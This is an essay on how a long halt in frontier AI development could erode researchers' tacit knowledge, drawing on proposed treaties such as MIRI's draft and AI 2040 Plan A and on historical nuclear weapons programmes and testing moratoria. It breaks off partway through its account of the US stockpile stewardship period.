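# Loss of researchers and tacit knowledge during a long pause in AI development

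## What a long halt in AI development would put at risk

A long pause in AI development would stop the training of stronger AI models, the research behind them, or both for several years. Its advocates want time to learn how to control very capable systems and to agree on rules for them. Most of the debate is about whether governments could agree on a pause and enforce it. Much less has been written about what would happen to the people who know how to build these systems. Researchers would take other work, teams would break up, and skills that nobody had written down would fade. This loss of expertise is a drawback for anyone who expects development to resume, but it may be closer to a safeguard for anyone who fears that the pause will collapse into a race.

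No government has yet imposed a long halt on AI, so the evidence has to come from weapons programmes that stopped, factories that closed and reopened, banned lines of research, scientists who lost their funding, and earlier lean periods in AI.

A government might order a laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable of their day, to train nothing stronger. The laboratory, with a few hundred staff, could still sell access to the models it already had. If the government lifted the order five years later and told the laboratory to resume, the servers would still hold the old models, their training code, the logs of old experiments and many internal memos. Some of the original staff would still be there, mostly keeping the old models running for customers. Repeating their last big training run looks like a matter of starting up saved code. Going beyond it, to the run they had been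 planning when the order came, would take judgement, and it is not obvious how much of that judgement would be on the servers.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that people know more than they can tell. His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards the fall, and for a given tilt, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

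Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it from each other by working together. Explicit knowledge is what people have put into words, equations, diagrams or code, which others can copy without the author's help. Know-how is everything a group needs to do the work in practice, and it includes both kinds of knowledge.

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory built the first ones in the late 1960s and made the design public in 1970. Collins visited laboratories that were trying to build their own, asked each where its information had come from, and published the results in 1974. The groups that succeeded had almost always had personal contact with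 a group that already had a working laser. He found none that had succeeded from written sources alone, and talking to a go-between who knew the literature but had no working laser was not enough either.

In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins later described a detail that helps explain the result. The laser works only if the wire between the capacitor and the electrode is short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show the wire's length. Scientists who had seen a working laser could copy its layout, including the short wire, even if they didn't understand why the length mattered.

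This was a small study of one device, and it concerned knowledge moving between groups that were all active at the same time. Extending it to a halt requires an inference: if builders needed to visit someone with a working laser, they would have nobody to learn from after a long enough period without one. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same inference about nuclear weapons when they argued that such weapons could be "uninvented". The parallel with AI is weaker because most of AI's recipes are software, and a copied program runs just as the original did, while a laser built from a circuit diagram may not work. But code usually records only the settings a team ended up with, not the ones it tried and dropped or why it dropped them.

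### Five ways to lose it

Know-how could drain out of the idle laboratory by several routes, and they run at different speeds.

The most immediate risk of a long halt is that researchers leave. Those who joined to build the next model have little reason to stay once that work stops, and those with the best offers elsewhere will probably go first. Each takes any knowledge they haven't written down.

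Staff who stay lose skill when they stop practicing. An engineer who could once tell from the shape of a graph that a training run was about to fail may, after five years of customer support, need time to work it out or miss it entirely. This loss is hard to see from outside because the staff list does not change.

A third loss is the new researchers who would have entered the field during the halt. Newcomers to a laboratory learn by working beside someone experienced and making mistakes under supervision, and a halt would stop this training. The loss would hardly matter over one or two years, but over twenty it may matter more than all the others combined, because many of the experienced researchers would have retired by then.

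Teams also break up, which does damage even if every former member stays in the field. One person knows the data, another knows which of the first person's shortcuts cause trouble later, and a third knows whom to call when something fails overnight. Rehiring all three into separate groups does not restore their combined knowledge.

Finally, tools and records stop working. Programs depend on other programs, particular chips and outside suppliers, all of which change or disappear. A memo that made sense to its twelve readers may make no sense to anyone else. Nobody finds out that an archive is broken until somebody tries to use it, so even archives, which look like the safest part of the stock, can fail unnoticed.

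These losses need different remedies. Paying researchers can keep them from leaving, but their skills may still fade from disuse. Good documentation helps when people leave but does little for a dispersed team. Small training runs might preserve skills and bring in newcomers, if the rules of the halt allow them.

### What the proposed halts would allow

The most detailed set of rules for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. In May 2025, its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* described a "Halt" as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, which might need decades of research before progress could safely resume. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation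 of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The treaty would have no end date. Its drafters expect it to last as long as the danger does, "potentially decades", and doubt that five years would be enough. The pause in the laboratory example above is therefore near the short end of what they have in mind. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of demonstrated success in AI alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

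Article IV covers training and measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the run uses. The times below come from Scher and colleagues, who count in H100s, an Nvidia chip that was standard for AI when they wrote.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week | Up to 100 seconds |
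| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve; listed techniques only | Up to two years | Up to about three hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions | Longer | Longer |

Further training of models that predate the treaty has a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for skills. Developers of frontier models keep clusters of that size busy for weeks or months. Under the treaty, the largest ordinary run would take such a cluster an afternoon. Engineers could still practise training medium-sized models by known methods, but they would get almost no practice at keeping tens of thousands of chips working together through a long run, except where the treaty's technical body authorised something larger in a field such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

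Article VIII's restrictions on research probably matter more for know-how than the cap on training. They cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into a controlled class, which could continue under monitoring, and a prohibited class. Governments could not support prohibited research in any way, including by "supervising, teaching, publishing". This would keep newcomers from learning prohibited subjects from experts, since a professor could not lawfully train a successor in them.

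The treaty would still allow a good deal of AI work. People could run existing models, and the treaty encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept, under *Why a research ban?* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms at home. They expect a ban on publishing such algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. That figure is a guess, but it is plausible that former researchers would keep their theoretical interests while losing their colleagues, experiments and machines.

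Article IX of the proposed treaty treats researchers mainly as a risk to be monitored. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they were employed, and place auditors inside former AI companies. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty may put technical experts out of work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills abroad, and suggest that similar incentives could complement penalties.

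None of the fifteen articles provides for keeping teams together or their skills in practice until the halt ends. The phrase "tacit knowledge" appears in an appendix on steps governments could take now, in a list of things to keep away from "groups of concern". This is consistent with the drafters' aim, which is to stop the technology rather than preserve it for later use. Still, a register of who used to do frontier research and where they work now would be useful to a government that wanted to call them back. Developers would also have to hand over their training code and data for every monitored run, which would create a kind of archive, though only of approved techniques.

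The drafters' headcounts suggest that the know-how is concentrated in few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors credited on six well-known models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 to Moonshot's Kimi K2, plus an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. They think the group that matters most probably numbers in the hundreds, and cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant budget of computing power to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's impression, and it may reflect caution about money as much as scarcity of skill. If it is roughly right, a few dozen people changing careers could cause a real loss of know-how.

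*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a very different kind of halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the proposal as a slowdown, and Semafor described it as a temporary pause. Each description fits a different part of the story.

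In the deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing facilities and stop all new training runs while negotiators work out the rules. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, this phase resembles MIRI's proposal and lasts about six months in 2029. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then resume training models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. This second pause can last as long as alignment remains unsolved.

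Six months is short enough for a company to keep its staff on the payroll, and for most of the 2030s the same firms would be doing much the same work. Plan A would even add to explicit knowledge. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one of its principles is that companies should publish basically everything about how they train their models. However, American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban "egregiously dangerous" lines of research, according to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

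The second pause raises a different problem, because human skill at building AI could fade even without a ban. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs and AI systems do most of the research, so people would no longer be practicing that skill.

The authors also discuss a longer and more complete stop, which they call Plan S, without dismissing it. In passages quoted in the *Short summary*, they say the choice depends on how stable a deal would be and how much safety research gains from stronger models. They worry that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. They think the best versions of it would stop first and resume after several years of planning, which is almost exactly the case of the five-year laboratory.

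In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including people whose know-how is at stake, signed a letter asking for the capacity to pace automated AI research, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. How much to slow that research, and for how long, would be a separate decision.

### Overhang, and two expectations about a restart

Skills may fade during a halt while other ingredients of AI accumulate. The main one is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. If factories keep making chips but nobody may use them for larger training runs, the gap widens between the best system that exists and the best that somebody could build. This gap, called the overhang, can also grow through better algorithms, if research continues, or through new data. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal broke down, the race might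 resume with ten or even a hundred times more compute than before. Plan A therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. Scher and colleagues address the same danger in advance. Their treaty would let the coalition cap the yearly production of AI chips, and its research ban is meant to stop algorithms from improving.

People disagree about how fast AI would progress after a halt ends. If progress stopped for five years and then resumed from the same point at the old pace, every later advance would arrive five years late. Those who expect catch-up growth think progress would be faster after the restart than before the halt, which would close some or all of the gap to the old trend. At twice the old pace, the field would be back on trend five years after the restart. They expect this faster pace because the chips would already be available, there would be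 five years of untested ideas to try, and money could bring back enough of the people who had left.

The opposite expectation is that recovery would be slow. Even with enough chips, a laboratory that had lost its experienced staff would have to relearn what they knew, partly through failed training runs. If that took two years, a five-year halt would set development back by seven. Some supporters of a long pause want recovery to be slow. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one person proposed destroying the chip factories and their most advanced machines and dispersing the companies' teams "so institutional knowledge is lost". The commenter reckoned that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge models again, but gave no calculation. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single country would need a decade or more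 to build its AI infrastructure after a general decommissioning of chips and chip factories.

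## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Anyone who expects a slow recovery has to explain how people could lose a technology whose documents survive. Scholars have developed this idea most fully for the atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disagreed with the usual view that nobody can undo the bomb's discovery, which a group of defence specialists at Harvard compared in 1983 to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) contains nearly the same text as the paper.

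Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi accepted in 1995 that, after half a century of publication, only a social catastrophe could erase much of the explicit knowledge about the bomb. Tacit knowledge is easier to lose because it is held by people rather than written down. If building a bomb requires a good deal of it, a long enough halt in design and production would destroy knowledge that people could not recover from documents.

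MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a gap of two generations would be long enough for some weapons-building skills to be lost. A country could still build nuclear weapons afterwards, they argued, but copying the surviving weapons, drawings and instructions would not be enough. Its engineers would have to reinvent part of what their predecessors had known how to do. The two compared this to flint toolmaking, which died out long ago in industrial societies. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves the craft, but nobody can be sure that they strike the stone as the original toolmakers did.

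MacKenzie and Spinardi made a narrower claim than "uninvention" might imply. In their abstract, they call nuclear weapons uninvented only in a "qualified" sense, and they did not think the weapons would become impossible. Their figure of two generations is an illustration that they did not measure or calculate.

It makes sense as a rough guide, though. Suppose designers finish their training at 35 and retire at 65. The last people with real experience would leave about thirty years after the work stopped. The last people they had taught, who had never built anything themselves, would leave about thirty years after that. By the same arithmetic, a field would lose only about a sixth of its experienced people to retirement during a five-year halt. Any larger loss would have to come from resignations, broken-up teams or lack of practice.

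### From six theorists to a staff of 3,000

MacKenzie and Spinardi began with the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. When it opened in 1943, physicists already understood the basic science well enough to predict roughly how powerful a bomb would be, and many thought the rest would be simple. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had written that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. John Manley, who drew up the first plans that autumn, allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join. He thought the design would be easy once the fissile material, plutonium or enriched uranium, was available.

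Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to process materials on the site, but the broader reason was that practical matters the physicists had considered details were hard. They had expected to buy one major component from the military, but ended up designing and testing it themselves. In the summer of 1944 they had to abandon one of their designs, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. The laboratory hired biologists, including an entomologist, because they were good at handling tiny samples. When the theorists' approach to one problem proved too formal, Geoffrey Taylor, a British fluid dynamics specialist, supplied much of the physical intuition they lacked. Manley had planned something like a large university physics department, but the laboratory became an organization of specialists with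 narrow tasks. MacKenzie and Spinardi later wrote in The Independent that technological skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

This history shows that the physics known in 1943 was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. Los Alamos may mainly have needed metallurgical and engineering knowledge that could be written down, much of which later was. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this objection themselves. They thought the historical record weighed against it, but only tentatively, because the historians who compiled the record had not been looking for tacit knowledge.

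The episode is also a reason to be cautious about headcount estimates. Manley's planned headcount was too small by a factor of about seventy, even though he was planning for some of the best physicists alive. Estimates of how few people could rebuild frontier AI, such as David Luan's figure of fewer than 150, have the advantage that frontier AI has already been built. But they may likewise include only the leaders and omit the organization around them.

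### What the designers could not write down

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. Computers had transformed the work by then. A modern design program had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, and the underlying physics was mostly settled. Computer-based design was therefore the part of the field where explicit knowledge was most likely to replace skill.

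The designers said it had not. Their programs were approximations, and it took experience to know which parts of the output to trust. They checked the programs against full-scale nuclear tests and considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy was within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

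A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and full training might take ten. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy at the two laboratories. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, puts the number at fifty even at the height of the Cold War, which conflicts with the peak of eighty. On any of these counts, the country's whole arsenal depended on the judgement of a few dozen people.

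Weapons designers held this knowledge collectively. Younger designers took their computer results to senior colleagues who had been through many tests, and every design went through a long review before production. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the Livermore laboratory in California, that perhaps one proposal in twenty would reach a full test, and that he had seen colleagues in tears over how their ideas were received. New designers learned partly by watching experienced people reject ideas, and an archive of approved designs would preserve little of what they learned that way.

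Judgement mattered in the factories too, because written specifications never covered everything and production workers had to learn how to handle what was left out. When a part arrived with a small nick or scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

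Some of the older interviewees remembered the three years from 1958 when the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing. The staff came to rely on their computer programs more and to trust them more, especially after some of the senior people left. One interviewee recalled that the young "really believe them if the old timers have left". A test after the moratorium showed that the designers had badly underestimated how weapons change as they age. In this case, the staff grew more confident without noticing that their judgement had declined, and a laboratory coming out of a halt in AI development might similarly overestimate its own readiness.

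These interviews may be biased, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear testing and one of their arguments was that designers need tests to keep their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their own programs. This is a fair answer to the charge of lobbying, but a weaker one to the concern that interviewees may have overstated the importance of experience out of professional pride. Supporters of a ban presumably shared that pride, and the sample leaned towards senior figures, who had the most experience.

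A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons, designed close to the point where a small change could make them fail. One of them conceded that much of the physics is "quite forgiving" in larger, more basic designs. A country that accepted a cruder weapon would need less judgement, although nobody knows how much less. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group without special skills could build a weapon if it somehow obtained fissile material. He later co-authored a more cautious assessment, which stressed the need for people with direct experience.

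For an idle AI laboratory, repeating the last training run would leave more room for error than attempting the next one, where ten years of experience would matter most.

### Attempts to copy the bomb

If the documents were enough, a country that had them should have been able to build a bomb much faster than the Americans did. If skill was the harder part, each new programme would have had to develop that skill itself, and even an intended copy of an earlier bomb might have come out slightly different. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who count Britain as the only one of these countries that had substantial personal contact with an earlier successful team.

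| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | 1968 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | 1967 |

The Soviet case is the closest to a restart from documents alone. The Soviet team included no one who had worked on the American project. It had a detailed description and diagram from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. The team already had ideas for its own bomb, but decided that copying the American one would be safer. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By Khariton's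 account, his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Engineering gave them more trouble than physics, and in 1948 the government brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy. The copy took four years with Stalin's full backing, and its makers did not consider it quite identical to the original.

Britain also had veterans of Los Alamos, more than twenty scientists who had to leave their papers behind when American cooperation ended in 1946. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the components and explain the principles clearly, but they were much less sure how to make things, since no one in the group had seen every part of the process. In 1944 planners had expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff,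 over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The British changed the weapon's design twice, partly for safety in the air, and solved some problems only in the last months before the test.

Britain therefore took longer than the Soviet Union, even though it had people who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had less money and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Still, twenty returning veterans were evidently no substitute for the organization they had worked in, which is a problem for any plan to restart AI development by rehiring a few well-known researchers.

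Pakistan's programme is a more doubtful case. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". But a source told MacKenzie and Spinardi privately that this account might be wrong, and they had no way to check. Dennis cites later news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, which apparently did little to speed up the work.

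If those reports are right, they matter, because fissile material is the main difficulty in interpreting the table. Every country in it had to produce its own. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. A design team waiting for material had time to solve its other problems, so the dates alone cannot show whether material or design delayed a programme. Urgency and budgets also varied. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi refused to estimate how long the design work takes by itself. A restart of AI could be just as hard to interpret. If a government had dismantled the data centres, a delay caused by a lack of chips would look to outsiders much like one caused by a lack of skill.

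Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 and did not have to wait for fissile material, because it could draw on the national stock. Its cleared staff could also read everything that Los Alamos had written down. But few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were too tense for easy collaboration. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left its test tower standing. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955. The early failures may owe as much to ambition as to inexperience, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos.

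Other parts of the record count against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The first tests of the programmes abroad all seem to have worked, which is surprising if their staff lacked a vital skill. Years of careful preparation may have made up for the lack, but that would mean a determined state could reliably rebuild the skill. Another piece of evidence against the argument is that the Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States, and China did it in three years. This may be partly because the Americans argued for years about whether to build a hydrogen bomb and doubted whether their early designs could work. There is also some dispute over whether the first Soviet and British tests in the table were of true hydrogen bombs.

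MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later steps. A simpler explanation may be that these countries already had an experienced organization at work when they took the later steps. If so, a halt that kept a core group building something would do much less damage than one that dismissed everyone.

### Why a second time might be easier

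MacKenzie and Spinardi gave several reasons why, even after a long gap, people would not have to reinvent the bomb from scratch. They would already know that it could be built. Before 1945, many French, German and Soviet physicists doubted that anyone could build one soon enough to justify the cost. The American bombs settled the question, and Stalin turned a modest research project into a national priority within months. Countries that built bombs later also knew which approaches had worked, so they could concentrate on one instead of paying for several at once.

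Related trades would preserve some of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons. The nuclear power industry trains people to handle the same materials and do similar calculations, and other military and civilian work maintains some of the remaining expertise. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought lasting disarmament would therefore also need control of fissile material and governments that no longer wanted the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) extends this into a broader account of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which includes the loss of its materials and institutions as well as the erosion of tacit knowledge.

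Dennis thought that a shortage of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a weapons programme, but that the programme would be likely to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He called the shortage a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. This fits the record better than the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, at least for gaps of less than a generation. AI development would probably have even more related fields to draw on, since MIRI's draft treaty would let people run existing models and build specialised systems.

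### Buying the skill: Iraq before 1991

A different objection is that toolmakers and programmers build skill into products that others can buy. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Particle accelerators changed in the same way. In the 1930s, to make sure that his cyclotron would run, the physicist Merle Tuve brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory where the cyclotron was invented. Today a company can order an accelerator from a supplier.

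Weapons programmes could benefit from this too. By the 1990s it was neither hard nor expensive to buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and some software descended from the laboratories' own programs was on sale. MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test how far such purchases could replace experience. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with high priority, ample funds, plenty of computing power and a fairly large trained workforce. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries, although foreign authorities intercepted some orders.

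By 1991, Iraq had been trying to build a bomb for about fifteen years without success. International inspectors examined the programme in detail after the Gulf War, and two analysts who studied the findings called a lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel". The Iraqis had produced at least five designs, which an American weapons designer judged to be primitive, but each better than the one before, as one would expect from people learning a craft without a teacher. They had not settled on a final version, and experts disagreed about how close they were.

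Iraq's government was rich enough to buy most of the equipment it needed, but still spent years learning to use it. As with the earlier programmes, it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill, because in 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply Iraq's fissile material, and the Iraqis had to turn to a harder method. Dennis thinks that they might have built a bomb eventually. He adds that foreign intelligence agencies misread the programme because they expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off, when it was repeating work the Americans had done in the 1940s.

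Buying equipment helps only if the buyer has people who can run it. This is a minor limit if any engineering graduate can operate the machine, but if it needs a specialist, the buyer has only replaced one bottleneck with another. In the early 2000s Libya reportedly expected the Pakistani nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan to supply a complete system for making weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill involved.

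Governments can also try to hire experienced weapons scientists. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states find their workforce if they are not recruiting unemployed Soviet designers. Hiring veterans is an obvious way to recover lost skills after a short halt, but it gets harder every year as they age and fall out of practice.

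### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's view comes from Livermore itself. In the early 1960s, American officials worried that many more countries might soon acquire the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for the next one, the "Nth country". Its experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The participants were physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. According to Wellerstein's *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), two recruits, with a third also taking part, had to produce a credible weapon design from public information, with computer support.

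The physicists finished their design in three years. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, reports the laboratory's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* adds that the physicists worked part-time and that their work included tests and a few controlled explosions. Officials then sent them to brief government agencies. After the last briefing, a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang" if anybody had built it.

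Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, saw the study as an official admission that essentially no secrets were left in the design of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept that. They knew of similar feats by students at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they agreed that much of the explicit knowledge had become public for good. The recruits also knew from the start that an atomic bomb would work, which Los Alamos had not known. The National Security Archive notes that this was the most important secret of all, and everybody had known it since August 1945.

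The Nth Country recruits showed that new PhDs could use public sources to produce a paper design that experts found believable. A working programme also has to build the parts, find out which are faulty, and give its leaders enough confidence to rely on the result. In the earlier programmes, this work took most of the people and caused most of the trouble. Britain had a good idea of the design from the start but still needed more than 1,000 people to work on the weapon, whereas the Nth Country team had three at most, working part-time.

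AI methods are mostly software, so turning a plan into a working product is probably easier in AI than in bomb-making. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to AI than to bombs. A few able newcomers with good documents, an existing codebase and enough chips might get surprisingly far, and they would do best with methods that had already been published.

The recruits also had help from Livermore's own designers, who had years of experience with nuclear tests and judged the design because nobody built the bomb. A field might not have such experts after decades of inactivity. Newcomers to AI could instead check their work by training a model and measuring its performance, provided that the rules and their budget allowed a few failed attempts.

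## What was lost when weapons programmes actually stopped

No nuclear-armed country has stopped weapons work for the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Several have given up part of the work for a shorter time, and Iraq lost almost all of its programme after 1991. These halts are the closest thing to a test of the uninvention argument, but none isolates the effect of lost skills, because buildings, budgets and safety rules changed too.

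### Three years without tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same. The laboratories stayed open, and designers kept working on weapons they could no longer test. Some feared that good scientists would not put up with this for long.

Some did leave. Frank Shelton, who had worked on tests in Nevada, the Pacific and Australia, resigned from the Defense Department during the moratorium. According to the biographical note in his *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer*, he joined a division of an aircraft company in Colorado and continued to study the effects of nuclear weapons. When testing resumed, he came back as a contractor and spent nine months on the 1962 tests in the Pacific. This is only one career, but it shows that a field need not lose people who resign if they move to a related problem and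 are willing to return.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and went on to set off the largest explosions yet. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes President Kennedy's complaint that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The United States set off a small underground explosion in Nevada two weeks later, on 15 September, but its large series in the Pacific did not begin until the following April.

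So both sides could still test after three years. The damage MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees remembered was that staff had come to trust their computer programs too much. The timing also suggests that preparation mattered more than lost skills. The side that chose the date could start with a full programme, while the side taken by surprise needed about seven months to start one. In a halt of AI development, a government that secretly planned to break the agreement would have a similar advantage over one that waited to react.

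### The promise of 1963

The fear of losing scientists outlasted the moratorium. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, would support the treaty only on four conditions, which they called safeguards. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009) reprints them. The second was to maintain modern laboratories and research programmes that would "attract, retain, and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources". Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders in writing that he would honour the safeguards, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

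Within weeks, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons laboratories, asked Congress for $17.9 million for twelve building projects. *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing, describes them in detail. The most expensive, a $5.9 million radiochemistry building at Livermore, would move people out of trailers. Other projects would replace wooden huts and wartime barracks and provide a bigger cafeteria. The commission had also agreed to let the University of California use Livermore's staff and equipment for a new graduate school of applied sciences, which would give the laboratory a supply of newcomers. The commission described the buildings as a continuation of existing programmes, so it might have wanted some of them without a treaty. But Congress clearly thought that retaining staff depended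 on decent offices and students as well as salaries.

It is hard to say whether the safeguard worked, because the treaty did little to halt weapons work. Underground tests remained legal, and the National Security Archive notes that the treaty made them routine, so the laboratories had plenty of real work to attract people.

The third safeguard was a promise to keep the equipment and staff needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Readiness was expensive, and underground testing made it seem less necessary. In January 1976 President Ford reduced the promise to keeping a "basic capability", and in 1993, thirty years after the Joint Chiefs had made this capability a condition of their support, Congress forbade the government to spend anything on it. A reserve of AI researchers kept ready through a halt of several decades would probably face the same budget argument every year, from people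 who may no longer remember why the reserve exists.

### Paying the laboratories not to test

A longer halt began in 1992. With the Cold War over, Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, which later decisions kept extending. The last test took place in September 1992. In 1993 Congress created what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains the existing weapons without exploding them. Its statutory purpose, according to Medalia, was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

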